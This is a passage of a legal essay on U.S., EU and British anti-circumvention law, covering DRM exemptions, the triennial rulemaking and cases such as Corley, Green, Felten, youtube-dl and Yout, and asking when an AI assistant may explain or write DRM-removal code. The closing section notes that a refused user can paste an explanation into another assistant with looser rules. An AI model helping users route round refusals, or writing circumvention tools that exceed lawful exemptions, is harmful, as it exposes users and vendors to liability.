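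He could face prosecution even if he makes no money. Federal law makes it a crime to wilfully reproduce or distribute copyrighted works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison, or three years for ten or more copies worth at least $2,500 in total. If the photo editor sells for $250, ten copies are enough for the three-year maximum to apply.

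People who download cracks may also be at risk under the trafficking ban, which covers importing. According to the law blog internetcases, the court in *Synopsys v. InnoGrit* (2019) thought Synopsys could prove a violation because InnoGrit had imported a crack file from an Iranian piracy website. American law can still apply when someone uses a foreign site. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes a March 2026 decision about Chinese companies that allegedly obtained cracked copies of Cadence's software from servers abroad. The companies argued that they had done nothing in the United States, but the judge rejected this because a licence file protecting the software was in California.

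### The closed activation server

The owner of the comparison site has the most sympathetic case. He paid for permanent use, and he cannot get a new key because nobody is issuing them. The vendor may have broken its promise by closing the server, although many licence agreements let the vendor end online services. If it sued him for modifying the program, it would struggle to prove any loss.

His position under section 1201 would be better if the program were a video game. Since 2015, one of the exemptions granted every three years has covered games whose authentication server has closed. The current version runs until October 2027 and applies to a player who lawfully acquired a complete game, meaning one that does not depend on copyrighted content stored on the company's server. The company must have announced the end of support and ended it, or the server must have been unavailable for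 at least six months. The exemption then lets the player modify the game to restore personal, local play, but not to revive online play. A related provision covers libraries, archives and museums that preserve games.

This exemption does not cover a photo editor. A similar one, which lapsed in 2012, covered ordinary business software locked by an obsolete *dongle*, a small device that plugs into the computer, if the dongle was damaged or had stopped working. Reviving an abandoned photo editor seems to harm the vendor no more than reviving an abandoned game, so the different treatment is hard to justify on that ground. Congress required people who want an exemption to ask for one, and players and archivists did so.

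Even a player with an exemption may have trouble finding help, because the exemption covers his own act of circumvention but not trafficking in circumvention tools.

He may have a stronger copyright argument if he lives outside the Ninth Circuit. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), a programmer fell out with a company that had paid him to write software, and he objected to it modifying the programs. The Second Circuit held that the company owned its copies, though it had no formal title to them, and could adapt them to keep them useful. But the case did not involve section 1201, and custom software is easier to treat as the customer's property than a mass-market program with many restrictions.

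The safest solution is for the vendor to remove the check. When Adobe shut down the activation server for its Creative Suite 2 programs in December 2012, it gave existing customers versions that did not need activation. An assistant could first look for an official replacement like this.

### Interoperability under section 1201(f)

The owner may not need the old program if he only wants to open the photographs he edited with it. Section 1201(f) allows a lawful user to circumvent an access control for the sole purpose of finding out what an independently created program needs to work with the protected one, if that information is not already readily available. The user may also develop the technical means to make the programs work together, and share them with others only for that purpose. None of this is allowed if it involves copyright infringement, and sharing must not violate other laws.

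A converter that lets a different photo editor open his files fits this purpose well. If an assistant can write one by examining files he made himself, he may not have to circumvent anything. A patch that only makes the original program start does not connect it to a new program, so section 1201(f) is a poor fit.

In *Lexmark*, the Sixth Circuit thought Static Control could probably use the interoperability defence, because its chip contained its own software and made refilled cartridges work with the printer. The Eighth Circuit was stricter in *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), another case brought by Blizzard and its affiliates. Volunteers had written a free alternative to Battle.net, the company's service for online play. The official service checked that each player had a valid key that nobody else was using, but the replacement did not. The court rejected the defence because the replacement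 let people play unauthorised copies. It also enforced the licence agreement's ban on reverse engineering.

*Davidson* is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a substitute activation server. But Blizzard was still running the original service, so the court did not have to decide what happens when the official server has shut down.

### The EU's Software Directive

European law gives buyers of software more freedom. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company sells a copy of its software when it grants a permanent licence for a price reflecting the copy's value. A European who paid for the photo editor on those terms is therefore a lawful acquirer of a copy, even if the agreement says he has only a licence.

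The Software Directive lets someone who has lawfully acquired a program copy and alter it where this is necessary to use it for its intended purpose, including to correct errors, unless the contract specifically provides otherwise. Article 6 also lets them *decompile* the program, converting the code that runs on a computer into something a programmer can read, if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. A contract cannot exclude the Article 6 right, so a European can build the file converter even if the licence forbids reverse engineering.

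In *Top System v. Belgian State* (2021), the Court of Justice considered whether someone may decompile a program for a reason other than interoperability. Top System had developed applications for Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office. When the applications malfunctioned and the parties could not agree on a fix, Selor decompiled part of Top System's software and disabled a faulty function. Top System sued, arguing that the directive allowed decompilation only for interoperability.

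The Court ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, and that this can include switching off the function that causes them. The purchaser does not have to meet the conditions of Article 6, but may decompile only as much as the correction requires and must follow any contract terms on how errors are corrected. The contract may, for example, make the vendor responsible for fixing errors, but it may not rule out correction altogether.

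It is uncertain whether a closed activation server counts as an error. The Court defined an error as a defect that makes the program malfunction, and a check that blocks the program when the server doesn't respond is working as the vendor designed it. The owner of the comparison site could argue that the check now prevents a paying customer from using the program for its intended purpose, and that disabling it is much like what Selor did. This seems a reasonable extension of *Top System*, particularly if the vendor no longer offers a fix, but the Court has not endorsed it.

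The designer has a weaker argument, because the program works properly and she can ask the vendor for another key. The student's right to use the program ends with his trial, and the directive gives the uploader no right to distribute copies.

The directive is also more lenient than section 1201 on circumvention itself, because it does not specifically prohibit getting past a lock on a computer program. It requires countries to act against people who circulate tools whose *sole* intended purpose is unauthorised circumvention, or who possess them for commercial purposes. However, the Court of Justice has applied the stricter rules on films and music to video games, because a game contains artwork and sound as well as code. Those rules do prohibit the act of circumvention. A European with an abandoned game may therefore be worse off than one with an abandoned photo editor, whereas in the United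 States an exemption covers the game player but not the photo editor's user.

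## Removing copy protection from books, films and games the user has bought

Over ten years, a reader has bought about 200 e-books from one online shop. The shop encrypts them so they open only on its devices and in its app. This encryption is a form of *digital rights management* (DRM), technical protection that controls how people copy or use books, films, music and games. Her device has broken, and she wants to read the books on another company's device. Her father, who is blind, buys e-books from the same shop, but the encryption blocks his screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen. Both ask an AI assistant for a script that removes the encryption and saves the books in an open format.

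Although neither the father nor his daughter plans to give anyone a copy, American law probably prohibits her from running the script. It lets him run it, but it may prohibit anyone else from writing it for him.

An assistant should first find out whether the files have DRM, since some publishers sell e-books without it. Converting an unprotected file is ordinary programming and doesn't circumvent copy protection.

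### Ownership and fair use

If the daughter had bought paperbacks, she could lend them, sell them or cut them up. Online shops usually license e-books instead of selling them, but even if she owned the files, she would need the copyright owner's permission to remove the encryption, according to the Ninth Circuit's reading of section 1201(a)(1) in *MDY*.

*Fair use* is the American rule that allows some copying without permission, for example to criticise or study a work. It is a defence to copyright infringement, and section 1201 expressly preserves it. But under *MDY* a publisher can sue over circumvention without proving infringement, so the daughter could lose even if her copying is fair use. The Second Circuit took a similar view of fair use in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The daughter would do better under the Federal Circuit's decision in *Chamberlain*, which requires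 a link to infringement, as long as her copying is lawful.

Copying a purchased book from one device to another may not infringe copyright. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that recording a television programme at home to watch later is fair use, and moving a book between devices looks at least as harmless. A publisher would reply that it sells the same book for the other device. In 2015 the Copyright Office rejected proposals to let people move films and e-books to other devices, because it was not persuaded that such copying is fair use.

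A publisher would rarely learn what a reader does with her books at home, and would gain little by suing a paying customer. The reader's practical risk is therefore small, though removing the copy protection may still be unlawful.

### The three-yearly rulemaking

Congress expected that the ban on circumventing access controls might sometimes stop people from using works lawfully, so it created what the October 2024 final rule calls a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt users of particular classes of works from the ban for the next three years.

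Anyone may petition for an exemption. A request for a new one can begin as a short description in plain language, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). The evidence comes later, in three rounds of written comments, first from supporters, then from opponents, then from supporters in reply. The Office then holds online hearings on whatever remains unclear. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults an agency in the Commerce Department and recommends which exemptions to grant. The Librarian of Congress makes the final decision.

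Supporters must show that the ban will, more likely than not, hinder non-infringing uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register considers how available the works are, including for archives and education, and how the ban affects activities such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. She also considers how circumvention would affect the works' market value. The daughter would first have to prove that moving her e-books is not infringement, and the 2015 proposals failed on that point.

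Renewing an exemption is much easier. Someone with personal knowledge of the subject briefly explains why people still need it and swears that nothing important has changed. But an exemption lapses if nobody petitions to renew it, even if no one has shown that the need has ended. One that let players with physical disabilities use alternative video game controllers lapsed this way in 2024.

The scheme works best for groups with lawyers and experience of earlier rounds. Organisations representing blind people jointly petitioned to renew the e-book exemption in that round, and 41 people from 19 groups gave their views at the hearings. A reader with 200 locked books has the same right to take part, but she would have to build a legal and factual case largely alone.

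A well-prepared petition can still fail when section 1201 is not the main obstacle. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Register concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption could not change.

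### The exemptions adopted in October 2024

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, the regulation now in force, contains the father's exemption. It applies to e-books and published sheet music whose protection blocks a read-aloud function or interferes with screen readers or other assistive technology. He must have a disability that prevents him from reading ordinary print and must have obtained the book lawfully. The copyright owner must also have received, "as appropriate", the market price of an ordinary copy. He is blind and paid the shop's price, so he qualifies. Organisations that supply accessible books, such as libraries for the blind, may also use the exemption.

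The Code of Federal Regulations once limited the exemption for blind readers to books for which every e-book edition blocked both the read-aloud function and screen readers. A blind reader who had already paid for a locked edition was therefore not covered if another shop sold an accessible one.

No exemption covers the daughter's wish to read her books on a different device. She may, however, get past the locks on her broken reader's own software if repairing it requires this. Repair means restoring the device to its original specifications, and she may not use it to gain access to other copyrighted works. She can therefore fix the old reader and open her books on it, but she cannot decrypt them. Another exemption lets people install other software on phones and tablets, but it excludes devices designed mainly for one kind of media, which probably rules out a dedicated e-reader. If her new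 device is a tablet, the shop's own app may let her read the books without circumventing any locks.

Film buyers have narrower rights. Documentary makers, teachers and people making non-commercial videos may take short excerpts from protected discs or streams for purposes such as criticism and comment. They must either reasonably believe they cannot get good enough footage without circumvention, or use screen-capture software that appears to record films only after lawful decryption. No exemption covers someone who wants to copy a whole film to a tablet, or a deaf viewer who wants to add captions at home. The captioning exemption covers only disability offices and similar units at schools, colleges and universities. Blind readers are allowed to circumvent protection for themselves, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

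A literature student might ask an assistant to decrypt thousands of novels so that she can count how often certain words appear. The exemption for *text and data mining*, which means analysing large collections by computer, covers her only if she works under the direction of a researcher at a non-profit college or university. It would not cover an independent scholar doing the same analysis. The institution must own its copies or have a licence with no time limit, and must keep the collection secure. The student may look at the books only for that research or for teaching.

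The most useful game exemption for players is still the one for games whose authentication servers have shut down. The repair exemption also lets owners repair or replace a console's optical drive, but they must then restore any protection they disabled.

None of these exemptions cancels a contract. If the shop's terms forbid removing DRM, the father may be breaching them even though the Librarian has exempted him, and the shop could close his account.

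### The round that ends in 2027

The current exemptions run until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 renewal petitions, and that on 28 October 2026 the Register announced plans to recommend renewing all but one exemption. The father can therefore expect to keep his until October 2030. The Office set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten classes of new, expanded or disputed exemptions. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters may reply until 22 March.

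The disputed exemption covers the repair of medical devices. On 1 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had rejected a challenge to it from two industry groups and ruled that such repairs are fair use (Weld, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*). Opponents still raised enough objections to renewal to require a full review, so an exemption's supporters may have to defend it again even after winning in court.

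The Trump administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter as Register of Copyrights in 2025. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court refused to suspend an order keeping her in office (Mondaq, *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office's AI Training Report*, 2026). In October, the administration was still asking the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her, according to Lidgett's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* (2026).

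### Permitted acts and forbidden tools

The father may decrypt his books, but he needs a program to do it, and the trafficking bans still apply to anyone who supplies one. Only Congress can change those bans. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in a footnote to its June 2026 notice that the statute gives no authority to make exemptions from them.

A user who can program could write the tool himself. This still carries some risk, because the bans cover making a tool as well as selling it. But he has a good argument that they don't cover a tool he makes for his own use. The statute's list of forbidden acts ends with "or otherwise traffic in", which suggests that the whole list concerns dealings with other people. An exemption would also make little sense if its users could not make the tools they need to use it.

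Most readers cannot write such a program and would need help. Some exemptions mention helpers. A patient may have someone else get data from his medical device, and a car owner may have someone obtain the vehicle's data for him. The e-book exemption covers organisations that serve blind people but does not mention friends or relatives. If the daughter runs the script on her father's books, she can argue that she is only doing what he may do himself. A publisher could answer that other exemptions mention such helpers and this one does not.

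There is good reason to treat tools for removing copy protection more strictly than the act of removing it. A program that opens a book for a blind reader can also open it for someone who wants to post it online, and one programmer can supply thousands of people. But people who may lawfully remove the protection then have to find tools that may be illegal to supply, which fits poorly with the scheme's purpose as a fail-safe.

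An AI assistant can write the script for the father if he does not know how. His exemption covers him when he runs it, but does not protect the assistant's vendor if a court decides that the vendor made or provided a forbidden tool. The assistant also cannot confirm that he is blind or that he bought the books.

If the assistant refuses, the user may be left with a legal right and no lawful way to use it. The assistant can reduce that harm by explaining the exemption and helping him find an accessible copy. The shop's app may have a read-aloud setting he has missed, and the publisher may sell an edition that works with screen readers. A library for the blind can use the exemption itself and may already have the book. These options can work for a few titles, but they are less satisfactory for someone with a large collection, especially if some of the books are obscure.

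### *Green v. Department of Justice*

In 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government for two men who wanted to publish circumvention code, seeking to have section 1201 struck down as a violation of free speech. Matthew Green is a computer science professor who researches security. Andrew "bunnie" Huang is an inventor who designed NeTVCR, a device with code for getting past a system that stops unauthorised devices from playing or copying digital video. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2022 opinion in *Green v. United States Dep't of Justice*, Huang wanted to publish the code to "communicate to others how the technology works" but feared prosecution.

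In 2019 a district judge dismissed their challenge to the statute as a whole, but let them argue that it was unconstitutional as applied to their own projects. He later refused to protect them from prosecution while the case went on, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in December 2022. Judge David Tatel's opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does*, reasoned that the ban applies to Huang's code because of what happens when someone runs it, regardless of any ideas it expresses. A law of this kind is constitutional if it serves a substantial public interest without restricting speech more than necessary, and Tatel thought the ban probably met that test. Green's request failed because the government had conceded that his planned academic book would not violate the statute.

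Green and Huang then returned to their broader argument that fair use is protected speech and that section 1201 stifles it, according to Stanford Fair Use's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). For example, a film critic who may lawfully quote a scene cannot do so if the law forbids her to unlock the disc. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in August 2024 in an opinion by Judge Cornelia Pillard. To have the entire statute struck down, Green and Huang had to show that it restricts a disproportionate amount of protected speech, and they could not because it mainly regulates conduct. The publishers' association AAP, which filed a brief in the case, highlights the court's comparison of circumvention to trespass.

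That comparison fits the daughter poorly, because she has paid for the book she would be breaking into. But the court had to decide whether the ban restricts speech, and unlocking her own book is no more expressive than unlocking someone else's.

Green and Huang also attacked the rulemaking held every three years as a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court rejected this too. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA* summarises the holding as being about conduct, not speech. That is slightly too broad, since Tatel had applied a free-speech test to Huang's code two years earlier. If a publisher sues someone over a particular piece of writing, that person could still raise the First Amendment. This doesn't help the father, who wants a working tool and has nothing to publish.

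### The European Union

Article 6 of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive requires member countries to prohibit circumventing DRM and supplying tools to do so. It has no equivalent of the Librarian's list. Instead, under Article 6(4), if DRM prevents people from relying on certain copyright exceptions, such as those for teaching or disability, and the copyright owner has not offered a solution, the country must ensure that the owner provides one. Countries may, but need not, do the same for private copying.

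In principle, this is a better design than the American one, because a user who gets a usable copy from the publisher does not need a circumvention tool. But the duty does not generally apply to works that people obtain online, on agreed terms, at a time and place of their choosing, which is how almost every e-book shop supplies its books. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union described the supply of e-books for download in almost the same words, although it was deciding a different question. The daughter therefore has little to gain from Article 6(4).

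Her father is better off under a 2017 EU directive that implements the Marrakesh Treaty, an agreement on access to books for people who cannot read ordinary print. The directive lets him make an accessible copy of any book he has lawful access to, and unlike the American exemption, it expressly lets someone else make the copy for him. A contract cannot remove this right, and the exclusion for works obtained online does not apply to it. He can therefore ask his government to make sure the publisher gives him a way to use the right. The directive does not clearly allow him to break the encryption himself if the publisher delays.

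European courts may also treat toolmakers more leniently. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), which concerned devices that let Nintendo consoles run other companies' software, the Court of Justice held that technical protection must be proportionate, and that national courts should consider whether a less restrictive measure would work as well and how people actually use the device. A tool that people use mostly for lawful purposes therefore has a better defence in Europe than under *MDY*. This defence would be hard to use for a program whose main function is to remove encryption from commercial e-books.

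### The British complaint procedure

Britain turned Article 6 into domestic law in 2003 and has kept most of it since leaving the EU. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a copyright owner can sue someone who knowingly circumvents DRM on a book or film. Circumventing it in private is not a crime in itself, but making a circumvention tool for sale is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

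In Britain, a user can complain to the Secretary of State if DRM blocks a use of a work that copyright law permits. The minister can order the copyright owner to make the permitted use possible, and the user can sue if the owner disobeys. Users therefore don't have to campaign for a new exemption every three years. The process is still slow for someone who wants to open one book, because they have to involve a government minister and have no right to remove the lock while they wait.

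The procedure generally excludes works sold online on agreed terms, so the daughter could not use it for her e-books. She would have trouble even with films on disc, because the law does not permit the use she wants. In October 2014 the British government introduced an exception that let people make private copies of works they had bought, including onto another device. Music industry groups challenged it, and the High Court quashed it in July 2015 because the government did not have enough evidence that copyright owners would suffer little harm. The daughter therefore infringes copyright if she copies a film from a disc to her tablet in Britain, even if the disc has no lock.

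## Explaining how a protection works and building a tool that defeats it

The blind father is allowed to unlock his e-books, but section 1201 may prohibit anyone else from writing him the program he needs, though it doesn't prohibit them from explaining what encryption is. Many requests to coding assistants fall between a general explanation and a working program.

He could begin by asking how e-book DRM works. The shop scrambles the text and gives its own app the key. The weakness is that the key has to reach a device the reader controls, since otherwise he could not read the book. He could then ask about a system that failed, such as the encryption on DVDs, which newspapers and court opinions have described many times. Next he could upload one of his books and ask why his screen reader stays silent. An assistant can often tell from the unencrypted parts of a file whether it has DRM or some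 other problem. After that he might ask for a script that unlocks this one book, and finally for a program with an installer that he can give to everyone at his local association for the blind.

Explaining the principle or the history is ordinarily lawful in the United States, and so is analysing his file without decrypting it. Decrypting it requires an exemption. The biggest legal change comes when the assistant writes code that does the unlocking, because that code may be a forbidden tool even if only one person ever runs it. If he gives other people an installer, he too may be trafficking in a forbidden tool, which his exemption does not cover.

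Vendors set their own limits. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, is more permissive about neutral information than about instructions a user could act on. A vendor's rules can also depend on the user's stated intent. An assistant might refuse even to analyse the file for a user who says he will post the book online, although the analysis alone breaks no law.

### The three tests for a forbidden tool

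The ban in section 1201(a)(2) covers any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that its maker designed primarily for circumvention, that has no other significant commercial use, or that its supplier knowingly markets for circumvention.

An explanation hardly fits the list of things the ban covers. A publisher could still cite the exception for interoperability, which lets a person who has reverse-engineered a program share "information" as well as "means", and argue that Congress would not have needed to permit this if sharing information were always lawful. The exception for encryption research suggests the opposite. In the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, the way a researcher spreads his findings is one factor in deciding whether the law excuses his own circumvention, but he may give his tools only to collaborators and to people checking his work.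 Congress evidently expected researchers to publish what they learned without publishing the program.

A snippet of code is harder to judge. The ban covers components and parts, so even an incomplete snippet can fall under it. But a general decryption routine, like those in banking apps, has obvious other purposes and would probably pass all three tests. The same routine adapted to one shop's locked files might fail the first. The second test suits private scripts badly, because a script could fail it just for having no commercial use if the test is read literally. Nobody markets a private script, so the dispute would probably be about its primary purpose. A request to the assistant to "remove the DRM from this book" would be good evidence of that purpose.

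A finished program can fail every test, as the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, says Yout does. Yout is a website that saves copies of YouTube videos. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* reports the RIAA's claims that Yout's operator designed it for downloading, makes money from downloading and advertises it as a recording tool. The RIAA also objects that the site's name uses the first four letters of YouTube's. Putting a bypass inside a larger product with many innocent features may not protect a developer, because a court may judge the bypass separately.

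### *Universal City Studios v. Corley*

The leading American case on publishing this kind of code is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which the Second Circuit decided on 28 November 2001. Film studios had encrypted DVDs and licensed the keys to companies that made players. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software player and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a disc and copies the film to a computer. Johansen said he wanted to play films on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player.

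Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, wrote an article about DeCSS for its website that November. He posted the program alongside the article, with links to other sites that offered it, and explained that journalists have to show their evidence. Eight studios sued him for trafficking. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to stop posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to it. The order still allowed him to write about the program and describe how its authors had broken the encryption.

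Corley appealed on free-speech grounds. Judge Jon Newman, writing for the Second Circuit, agreed that computer code is speech. Programmers read code and learn from it, and instructions that a person can understand remain protected even if a machine can also follow them. But a program also does something when it runs. Newman compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, and held that Congress may regulate what the program does even if people can also learn from its code. Because the ban targets this function rather than any idea in the code, he applied the free-speech test that Judge Tatel later used for Huang's code, and upheld the ban.

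Newman also explained why a program differs from a blueprint or a recipe. A recipe produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to use it and does the cooking, whereas code can make a computer act at once, and the results can spread around the world just as quickly.

Corley had pointed to a clause stating that section 1201 does not "enlarge or diminish" free-speech rights in activities using computers and similar products. Newman gave the clause no weight, reasoning that Congress could not have diminished a constitutional right even if it had tried, and that Congress had stated in the clause that it did not mean to enlarge one.

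The distinction between code and recipe is less clear than the opinion suggests. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who testified at the trial, compiled an online gallery of the DVD descrambling procedure in different forms, including source code, a plain-English description, a T-shirt and a contributor's haiku version. A competent programmer could turn some of the English versions back into a working program without much thought. The court did not have to decide which of these forms the ban covers, because Corley had posted the program itself.

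The ruling on links followed the same reasoning. A link conveys an address, which is speech, and it also takes the reader there with one click. Kaplan had worried that people would be afraid to link to anything, so he required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for the link knows the tool is on the other site, knows that offering the tool is unlawful, and maintains the link in order to spread it. Newman upheld the order but did not decide whether the Constitution requires a test that strict.

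Corley's side compared the links to a newspaper's list of bookshops that sell obscene material. Newman answered that a court can stop a bookshop before it sells many copies, whereas software can spread everywhere before a court acts. An assistant that mentions DeCSS while explaining the case does not come close to meeting Kaplan's test, but it comes much closer if it finds a current download for a user who has asked for a way to unlock rented films.

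### Felten's paper

On the day the Second Circuit ruled against Corley, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a lawsuit about an academic paper. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, had invited the public to try to defeat several music-protection systems it was considering. Most were *watermarks*, signals hidden in a recording that a player could detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had defeated the watermarks within three weeks. They gave up their chance at a cash prize because claiming it would have required them to keep their methods secret.

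The researchers planned to present their results at a conference in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Shortly before the conference, an RIAA lawyer wrote to Felten on behalf of the group, warning that publication would exceed the challenge's terms and could expose the researchers to claims under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper. The RIAA then said it had never intended to sue. The researchers, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), sued to establish their right to publish, and they presented the paper in August 2001 with no objection from the industry. The judge dismissed the suit because there was no longer a real dispute, so no court ruled on whether a research paper can be a forbidden "technology".

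The government had told the court that the DMCA does not threaten scientists who study access controls, and it later made a similar concession about Matthew Green's book. These statements are reassuring, but they do not bind private companies, and a letter was enough to keep Felten's paper out of its conference. That letter relied on the terms of the challenge as well as on the DMCA, so publishing a paper can raise both a contract claim and a statutory one.

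The case of Dmitry Sklyarov, from the same summer, is better evidence of how prosecutors treat a tool. The FBI arrested Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, the day after he gave a talk in Las Vegas on the weaknesses of e-book encryption. The charges concerned a program he had helped write, which his employer, ElcomSoft, sold to people who wanted to unlock Adobe e-books. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft, which had denied breaking the law wilfully.

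### youtube-dl and GitHub's review policy

A finished program can also be hard to classify. In 2020, GitHub hosted the code for youtube-dl, a free, volunteer-maintained program that downloads videos from YouTube and many other sites. On 23 October, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sent GitHub a notice calling the program a circumvention tool. The RIAA cited automated tests in the code, which used songs by Taylor Swift and other well-known artists, as evidence of the program's purpose. GitHub took down youtube-dl and 17 copies of it.

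The notice differed from an ordinary copyright complaint because youtube-dl contained no music. The DMCA's takedown procedure, which lets the person who posted the material formally object and have it restored, covers infringing copies but not circumvention tools.

EFF wrote to GitHub on the developers' behalf, arguing that youtube-dl follows the instructions YouTube sends to every browser and uses no password or secret key. The developers removed the tests that used commercial songs, and GitHub restored the program on 16 November. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023) attributes the change of mind to feedback from developers and new facts about how youtube-dl works.

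GitHub also changed how it handles circumvention claims. Each complaint has to explain how the code circumvents a protection. Lawyers and engineers now review it before GitHub removes anything, and GitHub may bring in outside specialists. If it is unclear whether the claim is valid, GitHub leaves the project up. If the claim looks valid, GitHub normally gives the owner a chance to respond or change the code first. Developers whose projects are removed can still export data that is not part of the alleged bypass. GitHub set aside $1 million to help developers defend themselves against unjustified claims.

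The policy's test is whether code defeats an access control, regardless of whether its users will break YouTube's terms, which generally forbid downloading. That makes sense for a company that hosts tools with many uses, including preserving evidence of human-rights abuses and downloading videos whose creators allow it. An assistant cannot copy the procedure, because it has to answer within seconds and may have no finished code to examine. It could still adopt the presumption in the developer's favour.

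### *Yout v. RIAA*

No appeals court has yet decided whether YouTube's protection is an access control. In *UMG v. Suno*, a case about training an AI music generator, record companies describe the protection as a *rolling cipher*. Each video has a page address that visitors see and a hidden address for the underlying file. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with an algorithm that changes from time to time.

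Yout relies on a version of youtube-dl. Its operator, Johnathan Nader, sued the RIAA in October 2020, asking a federal court in Connecticut to declare his service lawful. The RIAA's notices had led Google to drop many of his links from its search results, which cut his advertising revenue. In *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Stefan Underhill (2022) dismissed the case. He agreed with the RIAA that Yout bypassed YouTube's measures to reach a downloadable copy, and found that Yout had not plausibly alleged otherwise.

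Nader appealed, and EFF (2023) supported him by comparing download programs to video recorders. GitHub formally supported neither side in its brief, but asked how anyone could circumvent access to videos that are open to the public. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) covers the two sides' later arguments. Yout cited a July 2025 decision about NewsBreak, a news aggregator whose bots had stripped the paywall code from a newspaper's pages. The judge found no circumvention, because the newspaper's server had sent the bots the full article. The RIAA replied that YouTube gives the public access to a performance of a song but withholds the song itself, meaning the permanent file. This argument is awkward because copyright law normally treats a file as a copy of a work, not as the work itself.

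The Second Circuit heard the appeal on 5 February 2024 and had apparently still not ruled by early December 2026. In March 2026 Yout cited in its support the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which narrowed an internet provider's liability for its customers' copyright infringement. The RIAA answered that *Cox* is about responsibility for other people's infringement, whereas section 1201 can prohibit a tool even if it has lawful uses. The RIAA's argument is stronger, since the three tests are in the statute and *Cox* did not interpret them.

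Other courts have moved faster. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Judge Dennis Saylor, 2026) let the record companies in *UMG v. Suno* add a claim that Suno had circumvented YouTube's cipher by using youtube-dl and a successor, yt-dlp. Suno argued that the cipher could only be a copy control because YouTube streams the songs free to everyone. Saylor answered that price is irrelevant. If film studios gave away a licensed player with every encrypted disc, the encryption would still control access. The cipher likewise controls access if YouTube's own player has to go through it to play a video, and he thought it reasonable to infer that the player does.

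Suno may still have a defence, because Saylor also accepted the reasoning of *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, the case about the borrowed password. Under that reasoning, a program that deciphers the address with a key YouTube issued might be lawful, while one that avoids the cipher would not be. Saylor could not tell which description fits youtube-dl and said it might fall somewhere in between. EFF's 2020 argument therefore remains open, and a programmer could change whether a downloader is lawful by changing how it works.

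A California judge allowed a similar claim against Apple to proceed in October 2026, after earlier rulings against Snap and ByteDance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. Lidgett (2026), in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*, reports another such ruling in New York on 2 November. These rulings let the cases continue but do not find that anyone broke the law. They concern companies that allegedly used downloading tools, while *Yout* concerns a company that supplies one.

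### When the next message can ask for the code

Newman's contrast between a program and a recipe assumed that a person would have to carry out the recipe's instructions. An AI assistant can do most of that work. The father can ask how his shop's encryption works and then type "now write that as a script", without understanding the explanation or the script. If the assistant can also run programs, it can test the script and correct its own mistakes. If it refuses to write the script, he can paste its explanation into another assistant with looser rules.

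On this view the distinction is mostly a formality, and an assistant that fully explains a protection but won't write the tool to defeat it only adds a step for the user. A vendor that took the objection seriously would have to restrict explanations too. It would then be withholding material that universities teach and that Felten's team published, most of which a determined user could find elsewhere. The restriction would mainly hurt students, journalists and people who want to know why their own files won't open.

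There are two reasons to distinguish between explaining a protection and building a tool that defeats it. First, a general explanation leaves out most of the work, such as finding out how a particular shop arranges its files and what it changed in its last update. An assistant can supply those details too, but the user has to ask for them, and then the request is no longer general. Second, we can tell more about what a user wants from a request for a tool. People might ask how e-book encryption works for many reasons, but someone who asks for a script to unlock one shop's books almost certainly intends to unlock some.

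People who know nothing about encryption can also reuse a working program to open thousands of e-books, whereas an explanation of how someone broke DVD encryption in 1999 does not by itself open any.

The distinction between a script for one person and a packaged tool for many has weakened more. It used to matter a great deal, because a programmer who helped one friend did little harm compared with one who posted an installer online. But an assistant can write a new script for each of 10,000 people. This would harm publishers about as much as a publicly posted program, even if nobody shared their script and no packaged tool existed. Whether the vendor has "provided" a tool in that case is a question about its own liability.

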